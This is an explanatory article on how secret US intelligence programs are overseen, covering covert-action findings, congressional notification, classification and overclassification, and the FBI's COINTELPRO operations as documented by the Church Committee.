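# Secret programs and the failures of intelligence oversight in the United States

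## Who oversees secret programs in the United States

Intelligence oversight in the United States is the system of laws, offices, committees and courts that supervises the country's spy agencies. Those agencies run programs whose methods, and sometimes whose existence, are secret, so voters, reporters and ordinary judges can do little to check them while they run. A much smaller group supervises them: the president and White House staff, government lawyers, two committees of Congress, one special court, and inspectors general, who investigate the agencies from inside. Congress built most of this system after 1974, when press reports and then a Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, exposed decades of illegal spying on Americans. The same system would have to supervise any secret US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people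 at nearly all intellectual work.

### The agencies and what they do

The US "intelligence community" has eighteen member organisations, according to *Members of the IC*, a list from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad, writes analysis for the president and carries out most covert action. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts telephone calls, emails and other signals. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is both a police force and a domestic intelligence service. Its agents investigate bank robberies and look for foreign spies and terrorists inside the country.

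The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) sits above all eighteen intelligence agencies, at least on paper. The director manages the national intelligence budget, promotes cooperation among the agencies and sets priorities for what they collect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2025). Day-to-day command mostly belongs to other officials. The head of the NSA answers to the secretary of defense, and the head of the FBI to the attorney general. The Senate confirmed the current director, Jay Clayton, on 28 July 2026, as Roll Call reported in *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence* (2026). MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that he also chairs the White House Super Intelligence Force.

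These agencies mostly do collection, which means gathering information. Examples include a CIA officer paying a foreign colonel for documents and an NSA analyst reading a ministry's email. Covert action is an attempt to change something, such as by secretly paying the colonel to stage a coup. The legal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, covers activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" in which the government intends to hide its role.

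The definition of covert action has a broad exception for "traditional" military activities. As DeVine (2022) points out in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, soldiers can secretly do things that closely resemble covert action. How officials classify an operation therefore largely determines who oversees it. If the Pentagon classes it as traditional military activity, the armed services committees supervise it instead of the intelligence committees, and they often learn of it only after it has begun.

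### One program from approval to inspection

Suppose a hostile state buys guidance chips for its missiles through private traders. The CIA proposes to set up a front company and sell the traders chips that fail in flight. Nobody abroad is supposed to learn that the US government is behind the plan, so it is covert action, which the CIA cannot start on its own authority.

Before a covert action begins, the president must sign a finding, a written determination that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the president can decide first, but staff must record the decision at the time and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours. The finding must name every agency that will take a significant part and specify whether outsiders will help. Under the U.S. Code, it cannot authorise an action that has already happened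 or one that would violate the Constitution or any statute. The Code also prohibits covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. At this stage, only the CIA officers who drew up the plan, the president and a few senior advisers know about it. The CIA director can drop the plan, or the president can refuse to sign the finding.

The CIA's general counsel and White House lawyers review the draft before the president reads it. On a hard question they can turn to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding. A firm opinion that the chip sale would break a statute would probably stop it. But all of these lawyers work for the president or for the agency that wants to go ahead, and their reasoning usually stays secret. Since 2010 the law has expressly entitled the intelligence committees to ask for the legal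 basis of a covert action.

No agency may spend anything on the chips until the president has issued the finding. The CIA also needs funds that Congress authorised for this purpose. Otherwise, it can draw on a contingency reserve or shift money from a lower-priority activity, but it must notify the committees first. Congress has a real veto here, because agencies may not fund any intelligence activity for which it has denied the money. Only the members and staff who handle the secret parts of the budget could use that veto knowing what they were blocking.

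The government publishes two totals for intelligence spending. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave $78.1 billion to the National Intelligence Program, which pays for the CIA, the NSA and other agencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. The Military Intelligence Program, which supports military operations, got another $30.9 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*. The Pentagon has asked for $50 billion for the military program in fiscal 2027, about 62 percent more than in 2026, and the details behind the increase remain classified. No law required the government to publish the national total before 2007, according to ODNI's *IC Budget*.

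Congress begins to oversee the program, rather than just fund it, when the president reports the finding in writing to the Senate and House intelligence committees, which should happen before the first chip is sold. If the president judges that "extraordinary circumstances" demand it, the report can go instead to the Gang of Eight, the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member of each party on the two committees. The other committee members then receive only notice that the finding exists and a general description of it. After 180 days, the president must open the finding to both full committees or send the eight a new statement of reasons for restricting access, and the law doesn't limit how many times the president can do this. The president can also skip advance notice, but must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why they weren't told beforehand.

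None of these legislators can forbid the chip sale. The law requires the president to inform the committees, but not to get their approval before starting. Legislators can object in private or try to cut off the money later.

One of the traders lives in Ohio, and the FBI wants to tap his phone. It needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the surveillance court), which works in secret and usually hears only the government. The NSA could read the email of the traders abroad under Section 702, a 2008 provision that has the court approve the rules for collection once a year without ruling on each target. A judge can turn down the Ohio wiretap. But no court approves covert action itself, and the judge would have no occasion to rule on the false company or the faulty chips, since the application would concern only one man's phone.

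The CIA's inspector general is usually the last to examine a program, either in a routine audit or because something has gone wrong. The president appoints the inspector general, the Senate confirms the appointment, and the reports go to the CIA director and Congress. The inspector general can read the files and question the staff but cannot order the program to stop. The director can block an inquiry to protect vital national security interests, but must give the intelligence committees the reasons within seven days. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (the privacy board), a federal body with access to classified material, would probably never hear of the chips because it reviews counterterrorism programs.

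Very few people outside the CIA could describe a whole secret program as it actually runs, though quite a few know part of it. The judge knows about a wiretap, the budget staff know a dollar figure, and the lawyers know the plan as it stood when they read it.

### Delegation to people nobody can watch

Economists and political scientists would call this a principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent who knows more about the work and may have different goals. Citizens, the principals here, delegate to the president and Congress, who delegate to agency heads, who delegate to officers and contractors. At each step, the people doing the work know more about it than the people they answer to.

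That is also true of a highways department, but its principals have easier ways to find out what it is doing. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that Congress relies less on patrolling agencies for misconduct than on "fire alarms", the complaints it receives from injured citizens, interest groups and the press. Secret programs prompt hardly any such complaints. The man in Ohio does not know about the wiretap, and no trade association will write to its senator about sabotaged chips. Overseers have to look for misconduct themselves, and they mostly see what the agency shows them.

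The reporting rules create some of this dependence. Agencies must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of collection as well as covert action. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), an internal directive lets each agency determine which of its activities other than covert action are reportable. Notice is generally due within 14 days after the agency determines that an activity is reportable, so the deadline does not apply if it never makes that determination.

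Briefings to Congress can also stop. *NYT Reports on Reforms in US National Intelligence*, published by Interfax in October 2026, relays a New York Times account that Clayton had restarted congressional briefings that ended under his predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard. The report is second-hand and relies on unnamed officials, but if it is right, a single appointee was able to stop one of Congress's regular sources of information for a time.

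Briefings can mislead overseers even when officers act in good faith. An officer who believes in a program will describe it favourably, and an overseer with no second source has difficulty telling a candid briefing from a promotional one.

### The case for secrecy

Much intelligence work would fail if it were made public. A foreign official who spies for the CIA may go to prison or die if a newspaper prints the official's name. Methods are nearly as fragile, since a target who learns that the NSA reads one network will move to another. Intelligence agencies can also depend heavily on a single method. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). That is the government's own figure, and it does not measure what the information achieved. Secrecy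 need not be total, however. Congress debates Section 702 in public while the targets stay secret and the collection continues.

Secrecy also preserves surprise. DeVine recounts that President Jimmy Carter did not tell Congress in advance about the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran because he was concerned about the operation's security. (DeVine dates the attempt to August 1980, but it took place in April.) Secrecy also keeps information from rivals. If the missile state heard about the faulty chips, it would test every chip it bought, and other states would learn a trick worth copying. A detailed budget would show a rival where the United States is investing and, by omission, where it is not.

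Critics of the agencies have generally accepted these points. The Church Committee held most of its hearings behind closed doors to protect sources and methods, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. Its vice-chairman, Republican senator John Tower, agreed there had been excesses but warned Congress against restraining the president "unnecessarily" on national security.

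The case for secrecy is much stronger against publishing information than against sharing it with a senator who can keep a secret. Officials argue that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and Congress accepted that argument for extreme cases when it created the Gang of Eight. Some reasons for secrecy also last longer than others. The need for surprise ends once a raid is over, but an informant may need protection for life.

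### Four tests of accountability

A program can stay secret and still be accountable if its overseers know about it, understand it, can stop it, and can eventually tell the public.

Knowing about a program means that someone outside the agency learns of the whole program early enough to influence it. The chip sale formally meets this standard because Congress receives the finding before the work begins, but it does so less clearly if only eight legislators read the finding.

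It is harder to establish that members of Congress understand a secret program than that they know about it. Congressional Research Service (2018) proposed that Congress examine the premises behind a secret activity, its effect on national security, whether it can work, what it costs, and its long-term or unintended consequences. A senator who has been briefed on the chips but cannot say what happens if one ends up in an airliner does not understand the program.

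The power to stop a program has to work without the agency's consent. Congress has this power because it controls the money, but a critical report from an inspector general can't force an agency to stop. How quickly the power takes effect also matters. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 when Congress failed to renew it, but the law allows collection to continue until the court's last yearly approval expires. The NSA can keep collecting until March 2027, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026), so the administration has about nine months to win a renewal while the program is still running.

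The official principles in ODNI's *Intelligence Community* ask officials to consider the public interest "to the maximum extent feasible" when they classify information, while still protecting effectiveness and people's safety. The agencies do most of that weighing themselves. An October 2026 opinion article, Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, complained that a surveillance court ruling critical of the government's searches for Americans' messages was still secret while the administration pressed Congress to extend Section 702. Requiring only that the public be told "eventually" weakens this test, because disclosure after fifty years helps historians but comes too late for voters to remove anyone who was responsible.

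### Dates, 1945 to 2026

- 1945: President Harry Truman disbands the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime spy agency.
- 1947: The National Security Act creates the CIA.
- 1952: Truman sets up the NSA in secret.
- 1953: The CIA organises a coup in Iran; no law requires the president to tell Congress.
- 1956: The FBI begins COINTELPRO, a secret program to disrupt political groups.
- 1974: The Hughes-Ryan Amendment requires a presidential finding for covert action.
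- 1975–76: The Church Committee investigates the intelligence agencies.
- 1976–77: The Senate and then the House create permanent intelligence committees.
- 1978: The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act creates the surveillance court.
- 1989: Congress gives the CIA an inspector general whom the Senate must confirm.
- 1991: Congress tightens the law on findings after the Iran-Contra affair.
- 2001: After the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush authorises surveillance without court orders.
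- 2004: Congress creates the post of Director of National Intelligence.
- 2008: Congress enacts Section 702.
- 2013: Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaks documents on mass surveillance.
- 2015: Congress ends the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records.
- 2026: Section 702 lapses in June, and collection continues under the court's last approval.

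## How information becomes secret and how much need not be

Classification is how US officials mark information as secret and limit who may read it. It matters for oversight because the marks and their accompanying access lists determine which legislators, judges and inspectors can see a program's records. Presidents, not Congress, have written most of the rules. Barack Obama signed the current set, Executive Order 13526, in December 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a unit of the National Archives, checks how agencies apply it. The order was still in force in August 2025, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

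### How a fact becomes secret

To classify the CIA's plan involving faulty missile chips, an official with "original classification authority" would first have to decide that it needs protection. The president and vice president hold this authority, as do officials who receive it from the president or by delegation. Agencies reported 1,661 delegations in fiscal 2024.

Under Executive Order 13526, an official who classifies information must find that the government owns or controls it and that it falls under one of eight subjects, such as military plans or intelligence sources and methods. The official must also be able to describe how its release could damage national security. Information is Confidential if release could reasonably be expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". If there is significant doubt about whether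 to classify information, the official is supposed to leave it unclassified. The order also forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. Earlier officials had classified information for such reasons, for example to hide experiments on people.

These decisions usually go into a classification guide, a list of which facts are secret, at what level and for how long. The guide for the chips might classify the US role as Top Secret and the front company's name as Secret, but not classify the fact that the hostile state imports chips. Agencies had 2,154 active guides after a review in 2017, according to ISOO's *2017 Report to the President*.

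Most people with a security clearance can do derivative classification, which means applying a classification decision that has already been made. A CIA clerk emailing a colleague about a shipment of chips, for example, looks up the marking in a classification guide or copies it from the memo she is answering. She does not have to judge whether release would do any damage, because whoever made the original decision has already done so. Agencies estimated that their staff made more than 49 million derivative decisions in fiscal 2017, against 58,501 original ones, or about 845 to one.

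One vague line in a classification guide can lead officials to classify thousands of documents. The Information Security Oversight Office examined nine guides in fiscal 2024 and found faults in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the person using the guide.

People with a Top Secret clearance may read a Top Secret document only if they need the information for an assigned task. Agencies add further controls, called compartments, to material about intelligence sources and methods. The strictest control is a special access program, which is open only to people named on a list. A CIA analyst who studies the hostile state's missiles, and has every ordinary clearance, might spend months trying to explain their failures without learning about the chips. ISOO, which checks these programs from outside the agencies, did not begin sending analysts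 to assess them until fiscal 2019, according to its *2019 Report to the President*.

### How a secret ends

The official who classifies something also sets a date or event for its release, normally within 25 years. At 25 years, records of historical value are supposed to lose their classification automatically, but agencies can exempt some material, so reviewers read the files first. In fiscal 2017 they reviewed 83 million pages under this rule and released 55 percent. Exempted records are reviewed again at about 50 years, and reviewers released 35 percent of those that year, down from 79 percent the year before.

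ISOO found that reviewers were mostly applying their instructions correctly, but that the instructions were too cautious. Many reviews are "pass-fail," so one sensitive line keeps the whole document secret. When someone asks for a particular record, reviewers black out the sensitive lines instead, and in 2017 they released all or part of the material in about 91 percent of cases. That figure is only roughly comparable with the 55 percent because agencies mixed counts of pages and documents. More than 20,000 requests for particular records had been waiting for over a year.

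Releasing a record can also require approval from several agencies. Even if the State Department agrees to release a document, the CIA may overrule it, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* points out. The National Archives, which holds many of the files, cannot release another agency's secrets on its own authority.

The government still has not released some records of obvious public interest. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) singled out two sets from the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of 2001. One is a 7,000-word summary of the material on al-Qaeda in presidential briefings from the three years before the attacks. The other is seventeen interview transcripts, including those of the president and vice president. The commission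 had wanted both released.

### Nuclear information is "born secret"

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment it exists, without anyone having to classify it. This "restricted data" includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of the material that fuels them, and on the use of that material to produce energy. It stays secret unless the government declassifies it, and it is not automatically released after 25 years.

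The executive order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act has no such limit, so the government reads it as covering even a private citizen's own ideas. The government tested this reading in 1979, after the writer Howard Morland worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing his article. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material, and no higher court ruled on whether the Constitution allows the act to reach that far.

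### Why officials mark too much

An official who classifies a document at too low a level can lose a clearance or a job or, in a serious case, go to prison. The executive order also allows agencies to punish needless classification, but they almost never do. Overclassification harms colleagues in other agencies, historians and voters, most of whom don't know that the document exists.

Officials can also gain from secrecy. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who chaired a federal commission on the subject, argued in his 1998 book *Secrecy* that agencies hoard secrets as assets and trade them with one another. But most excess secrecy can probably be explained without self-interest, because copying the marking on the last email is quicker than asking whether it was right.

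The order lets people with access to a document challenge its marking. They made 721 formal challenges in fiscal 2017, and 58 succeeded at least in part. The Defense Department accounted for 677 of the challenges, while six of the main intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, reported three in total. It seems much more likely that intelligence officers see no benefit in objecting than that they mark documents almost perfectly. ISOO called for more training and better incentives to use the procedure.

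### What the official counts measured

For decades ISOO asked agencies each year how many classification decisions they had made. Original decisions appeared to fall steeply in the figures from ISOO's *FY 1987 Report to the President*, its *FY 1997 Report to the President*, a National Archives announcement and later ISOO reports.

| Fiscal year | Officials with original authority | Original decisions |
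|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 6,721 | 2,030,770 |
| 1997 | 4,010 | 158,788 |
| 2016 | 2,215 | 39,240 |
| 2017 | 1,867 | 58,501 |
| 2024 | 1,661 | No government-wide count |

An original decision may cover one memo or a whole satellite program, and staff may reuse it once or a million times, so this drop does not show that secrecy fell by 97 percent. The Federation of American Scientists (2017), a research and advocacy group that tracked the figures, also noted that the decisions vary in importance. It still thought the fall to 2016 probably reflected a real reduction, assuming the faults in the data had stayed about the same. That assumption looks weak. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) had itself warned of the numbers' "misleading precision" and reported that the State Department's inspector general had raised doubts about State's figures. The count then rose 49 percent in a single year.

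The counts of derivative classification were even less reliable. Agencies estimated them by sampling, and ISOO found them increasingly hard to verify as work moved from paper to email. When its inspectors visited one agency that claimed hundreds of new classified documents in fiscal 2024, they found mostly replies and forwarded messages.

In September 2018, ISOO's director, Mark Bradley, suspended the forms agencies used to report their counts of classification decisions and their cost estimates (Bradley, 2018, *Reporting Waiver Granted for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018 Statistics*). He wanted a more accurate method, and agencies had complained that the forms were burdensome and often useless to them. A shorter questionnaire replaced the forms, but ISOO has not published a government-wide count of decisions for any year after 2017, so official figures no longer show whether the government is creating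 more secrets or fewer.

The cost figures have similar problems. FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018) reports that ISOO estimated the government spent $18.39 billion on classification in fiscal 2017, almost double the 2009 figure. Most of that paid for clearances, guarded buildings, secure computers and their management, so the total doesn't show how much protection was wasted. Later data are even harder to interpret. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and ISOO could not tell whether the spending had changed or only the accounting.

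### How much of it is unnecessary?

Nobody has reliably measured the share of classified information that needs no protection, and officials have mostly guessed at it. Carol Haave, a senior Defense Department security official, told a House subcommittee in 2004 that the share might be about half. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret. Rodney McDaniel, who ran the National Security Council staff's paperwork under Ronald Reagan, thought that only about 10 percent of classification protected legitimate secrets.

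These three people had read different files, and none of them drew a sample. They may also have been answering different questions, since a document can be classified without cause, at too high a level, or for too long. But all three had worked inside the system and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults, so their agreement that far too much is secret deserves some weight.

Auditors have found much less overclassification. The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required inspectors general to evaluate their agencies' classification practices once by 2013 and again by 2016. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2013 that he found no sign of widespread misclassification in a sample of documents, though some officials persistently misunderstood the rules. The Defense Department's inspector general found some overclassification but no sign that officials were using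 it to conceal wrongdoing.

Much of the gap probably arises because auditors mainly check whether a document follows the rules and the classification guide. If the guide makes too much secret, a document that follows it will pass. In its own inspections in fiscal 2024, ISOO found errors in 34 percent of the 161 documents it reviewed, but that is not a rate of overclassification, because the most common error was a missing list of sources.

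In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), the historian Matthew Connelly and his colleagues took nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s and trained software to predict which ones officials had classified. It picked out about 90 percent of the classified cables and wrongly flagged fewer than 11 percent of the others. When the researchers read the cables it got wrong, they found many that officials seemed to have marked too high and many marked too low.

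That is good evidence that officials treated similar material inconsistently. It can't show how much secrecy was needed, because the software learned from the officials' own markings and the collection still lacked the most sensitive cables.

### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971 *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published parts of the Pentagon Papers, a Top Secret Defense Department history of American policy in Vietnam. Solicitor General Erwin Griswold asked the Supreme Court to block further publication. In a sealed brief, he argued that releasing eleven items would do grave harm. The court ruled against him six to three.

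In 1989 Griswold wrote in *The Washington Post* that he had "never seen any trace of a threat to the national security" from the publication of the Pentagon Papers. He added that classifiers worried mainly about embarrassment. The Air Force accident report at issue in the Reynolds case also later proved not to match the government's claims about it.

Griswold's reversal is unusually strong evidence because he had argued the government's case himself and had no reason to disown it. But it is only one example, and the Pentagon Papers were easier to release safely than information about a current operation. They were a history that ended in 1968, and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked them, had withheld the volumes on peace negotiations.

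### Harmless pieces of a secret

Officials have a serious argument for classifying information that seems harmless, known as the mosaic argument. A freight invoice, a customs broker's name and a flight record might each look harmless, but together they could lead a hostile state to a CIA front company. An outsider who has only the invoice will see no reason to classify it Secret.

Combining harmless pieces of information can reveal something sensitive. In January 2018 analysts noticed that a public map of exercise routes, which the fitness company Strava had built from its users' data, showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan. No single user's routes had revealed much. The executive order on classification lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that the separate items do not.

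Almost any fact could be a piece of some mosaic, so the argument can justify keeping anything secret unless officials have to be specific. The legal scholar David Pozen, in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), accepted the basic idea but argued that agencies had used it in ways nobody could disprove. A fair test would require officials to tell at least a judge or legislator with a clearance which facts could be combined and what the combination would reveal.

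Secrecy also stops the government's own analysts from connecting related information. Members of the Public Interest Declassification Board and ISOO's director argued in November 2025 that chronic overclassification slows intelligence sharing within the government.

### Attempts to change the rules

The Moynihan Commission, which Congress created in 1994, produced the most thorough official review and reported unanimously in 1997. It treated secrecy as a form of government regulation in which officials decide what citizens may know and citizens cannot see the rule. It found that about three million government and contractor employees could classify information in some form. The commission asked Congress to put the classification system into law and to allow classification only where there was a demonstrable need. Congress largely ignored these recommendations. In September 2026, the Knight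 First Amendment Institute was still asking for such a law, along with financial penalties for leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify.

The White House started its own overhaul of classification policy in June 2022. By the end of fiscal 2024, talks on the overhaul had identified improvements but produced no new policies. Agencies have since tested software, including AI, to speed up declassification, and the Defense Department has introduced a new system for handling its growing volume of classified material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). Neither the software nor the new system changes what officials may classify.

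A president can change the classification rules alone, or release most secrets without changing them. Donald Trump said in mid-2026 that his appointee Bill Pulte could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). The remark alarmed former officials who feared for sources and foreign partners, though it did not change the rules. This power also lets a president publish the secrets that help the administration and withhold the others.

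## The FBI's COINTELPRO and the Church Committee

COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", was a series of secret FBI operations against American political groups between 1956 and 1971. Agents watched these groups and also tried to break them up and discredit their leaders, with methods that ranged from mailing *Reader's Digest* articles to provoking gang violence. The FBI ended the operations in April 1971, seven weeks after burglars took files from one of its offices. The Senate's Church Committee later obtained the records and questioned the agents, so COINTELPRO is unusually well documented for a secret program that ran for years with almost no outside supervision. The fullest account, the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), draws on more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents.

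### How an action won approval

Around 1970 the FBI's St. Louis office wanted to weaken ACTION, a local biracial civil rights group that practised civil disobedience, and a local branch of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The same woman was a leader in both. Two informants told agents that her husband had been asking suspicious questions about her and the Black men in ACTION, though they didn't know whether she had done anything. The agents proposed sending him an anonymous letter that would confirm his suspicions.

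A field office needed approval from Washington to send such a letter. The supervisor of the relevant program there wrote a recommendation and passed the proposal up. The lowest-ranking official who could approve it was the assistant director in charge of domestic intelligence, and many proposals went on to J. Edgar Hoover, who had run the FBI since 1924. Officials weighed the harm to the target. The man who supervised the program against the student left testified that he would ask what the FBI stood to gain if a couple split up, and whether that was worth it.

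The FBI sent the St. Louis letter. Four months later, the office reported that the couple had separated, which it called a "tangible result", and that the letter had contributed "very strongly".

Agents proposed 3,247 actions, and headquarters approved 2,370 (73 percent). Field offices usually had to report results every ninety days, and they claimed results for 527 actions, about 22 percent of those approved. The 527 probably include some coincidences, because headquarters told agents to give themselves the benefit of any doubt about whether an action had caused what followed, and it often rewarded success with a commendation or a bonus. But nobody systematically followed up the targets, so some people must have lost a job or a friend without the FBI hearing of it.

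FBI inspectors visited field offices to check that agents were following COINTELPRO's approval procedure and pursuing the program with enough energy. Their former head testified that nobody had told him to consider whether the actions were proper. The program's internal controls were strict, but they mostly protected the FBI. Officials who reviewed proposals were mainly concerned with avoiding "embarrassment to the Bureau", which meant public criticism or a target's discovery that the FBI was involved. For this reason, agents had to use paper bought in ordinary shops when they wrote anonymous letters.

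### From Soviet spies to student protesters

COINTELPRO consisted of five programs, each aimed at a named target. Four expanded well beyond the people the FBI had first described as dangerous.

| Program | Years | The FBI's concern | Who else became a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party USA | 1956–71 | Soviet spying and influence | Civil rights leaders, opponents of the House Un-American Activities Committee |
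| Socialist Workers Party | 1961–69 | Revolutionary rhetoric | Sponsors of antiwar demonstrations |
| "White Hate" groups | 1964–71 | Ku Klux Klan violence | Very few outside the 26 groups first listed |
| "Black Nationalist-Hate Groups" | 1967–71 | Urban riots | The nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference, most Black student groups |
| "New Left" | 1968–71 | Campus unrest | Nearly every antiwar group, all of Antioch College |

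The Communist Party was the target of 1,388 of the approved actions, more than half. The FBI began with a real foreign threat, since it had evidence that the party had taken part in Soviet espionage until the late 1940s. In 1960, however, headquarters ordered field offices to stop communists from infiltrating other organisations, which in practice ranged from the NAACP, a leading civil rights organisation, to a scout troop. Agents first targeted party members, then people supposedly under communist influence, and then people who took positions that communists also took, such as support for school integration.

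By then it was very hard for a target to prove his innocence. The FBI's New York office investigated an adviser to Martin Luther King Jr. and concluded that he did not sympathise with the communists. Headquarters replied that there was no substantial evidence he was anti-communist either, and told the office to continue investigating him.

Later programs dropped the foreign connection almost entirely. The FBI had no evidence that the Socialist Workers Party spied for anyone, and it conceded that the party had never engaged in organised violence. In the letter that opened the program against the party, the FBI complained that it was running candidates for public office. The supervisor of the "New Left" program could define the term only as "more or less an attitude". Agents once targeted two students for defending the use of a four-letter word, even though the agents noted that the New Left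 did not seem to be behind the protest.

The FBI could widen its targets this way because no law defined "subversion". Attorney General Robert Jackson warned in 1940 that the government had definite standards for murder and larceny but not for subversive activity. In 1924 Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone had tried to limit federal investigators to violations of the law. President Franklin Roosevelt's administration put the FBI back into political intelligence in 1936, and Congress did not seriously examine the results for forty years, according to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976).

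Several agents defended going beyond the law by arguing that smaller groups would commit less violence. They thought it made sense to deter people from joining, even if neither the recruit nor the group had been violent. Agents also blamed the Supreme Court. The head of the COINTELPRO unit testified that the Court's rulings had made it impossible to prosecute communists under the Smith Act, which outlawed advocating the overthrow of the government. The committee pointed out that those rulings came in 1957, a year after the program began, though he may have been thinking of an earlier case.

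The program against the Ku Klux Klan is the best argument for COINTELPRO. Klansmen were murdering civil rights workers, local police often refused to act, and the FBI had enough informants to choose its targets fairly precisely. Agents considered it the most successful of the five COINTELPRO programs, although the unit chief admitted that ordinary methods might eventually have worked too. That judgment rests on the word of people who ran the program. The FBI also went on to use many of the same methods against people who had committed no violence.

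### What the agents did

About 28 percent of approved actions aimed to divide groups or set them against each other, and roughly the same share consisted of propaganda. In Chicago, agents sent an anonymous letter to the leader of a violent street gang, the Blackstone Rangers. They told him that the Black Panther Party, a militant Black organisation, had "a hit out for you". The FBI hoped he would retaliate. In San Diego, agents sent a critical article from the Panthers' newspaper to the leader of a rival group called US, and reported that the group's members had then assaulted a Panther who was selling the paper. Field offices reported at least four assaults as "results".

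Agents also falsely labeled loyal group members as police informers. They used this method in all five programs, including against members of groups known to have killed informers. George Moore, who ran the FBI's racial intelligence section, was sure that it had caused no deaths in the cases he knew of. He said it "just happened that way" when asked whether this was luck or planning.

Some actions were closer to pranks. Before the 1968 Democratic convention, agents filled in 217 housing forms with false names and addresses, which sent demonstrators on long trips to houses that did not exist. Agents also answered a newspaper's advertisement for a pilot to drop flowers on the Pentagon, and left the publisher at the airport with 200 pounds of flowers and no pilot.

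The Church Committee classified about 18 percent of approved COINTELPRO actions as direct attacks on speaking, teaching, writing or meeting. In the New Left program, the share was 39 percent. Agents anonymously pressured one university about two instructors who were paying for a student newspaper, and the field office reported that the university's president had put both on probation. Another 9 percent of actions involved using other parts of government against a target. The FBI got a professor's taxes audited to distract him from politics. It also arranged for reporters to cover a convicted Klan leader's speech, then passed the stories to the judges hearing his appeal.

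### The campaign against King

In August 1963 FBI analysts described communist attempts to influence the civil rights movement as an "obvious failure". Hoover rejected that conclusion, and within days, after King's "I have a dream" speech in Washington, the analysts' division called King the country's "most dangerous and effective Negro leader". The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) points out that the facts had not significantly changed. The analysts had probably learned what their director wanted to hear. Hoover later testified to Congress that communist influence on the movement was "vitally important".

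Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved a wiretap on King in October 1963. Agents also hid microphones in his hotel rooms. They could rely on a 1954 memo from an earlier attorney general, which left the use of microphones in national security cases to the FBI's "intelligent restraint". In November 1964 the FBI mailed King a tape of recordings from the microphones with an anonymous note. King and his advisers understood the note as a threat to release the tape unless he killed himself.

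FBI officials tried to discredit King with members of Congress, ambassadors, foreign heads of state, churches, universities and reporters. They also planned to choose a replacement for him as leader of Black Americans. On 4 March 1968, a month before King's assassination, headquarters told field offices to prevent the rise of a "messiah" who could unify the Black nationalist movement. It named King as a candidate because he might one day abandon nonviolence.

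The FBI filed some of its actions against King as ordinary investigation rather than COINTELPRO, so the total of 2,370 COINTELPRO actions leaves out part of the bureau's most notorious campaign.

### Mail, telegrams, watch lists and CHAOS

Between 1953 and 1973 the CIA opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters inside the United States, and used them to build an index of almost 1.5 million names. The FBI opened at least 130,000 more in eight cities between 1940 and 1966. CIA officials knew that opening mail was a crime, but they worried about its "flap potential", the trouble that exposure would cause. In 1970 the heads of both agencies signed a document for President Richard Nixon that described mail opening as illegal, falsely stated that it had ended, and asked him to resume it. He agreed, then withdrew his approval five days later, but the CIA kept opening letters.

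In SHAMROCK, three telegraph companies secretly gave the NSA and its military predecessors millions of private telegrams sent to, from or through the United States. The arrangement lasted until May 1975. No court approved it, and the senders had no way to find out.

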